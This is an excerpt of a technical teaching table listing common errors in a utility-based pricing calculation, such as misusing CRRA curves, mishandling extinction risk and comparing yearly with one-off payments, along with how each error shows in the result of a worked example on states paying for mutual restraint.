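Most mistakes in this calculation leave a recognisable sign in the answer. The figures in the table come from the worked example.

| Error | How it shows in the result |
|---|---|
| Using the average payoff as the price | A tenfold larger prize gives a roughly tenfold larger price |
| Assuming that concave utility has a ceiling | The price grows more slowly than the prize but never levels off: 1.8, 27, 893 |
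| Assuming that a finite price is affordable | The bill is larger than the buyers' combined income |
| Comparing a yearly price with a one-off payment | The two differ by a factor of 30 or so, depending on the interest rate |
| Treating extinction as zero income on a plain CRRA curve with a gamma of 1 or more | The state gives up everything to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk |
| Leaving extinction out | A state facing a 10 percent risk still asks for 60 percent of its income, when it should be willing to pay |
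| Valuing defeat at zero | The state keeps the agreement until its chance of winning reaches 86 percent instead of 20 |
| Using the price of joint restraint for a state that stops alone | The state seems willing to pay 3 percent when it would want 3.4 times its income |
| Letting each rival use its own odds | The chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, and both prices are too high |
| Reading a gain in utility as a gain in income | An 8 percent concession looks sufficient when the state needs 92 percent more income |
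| Offering money for a loss larger than the headroom | The formula gives a negative income: a 20-point loss of security at a gamma of 2 returns −2 |
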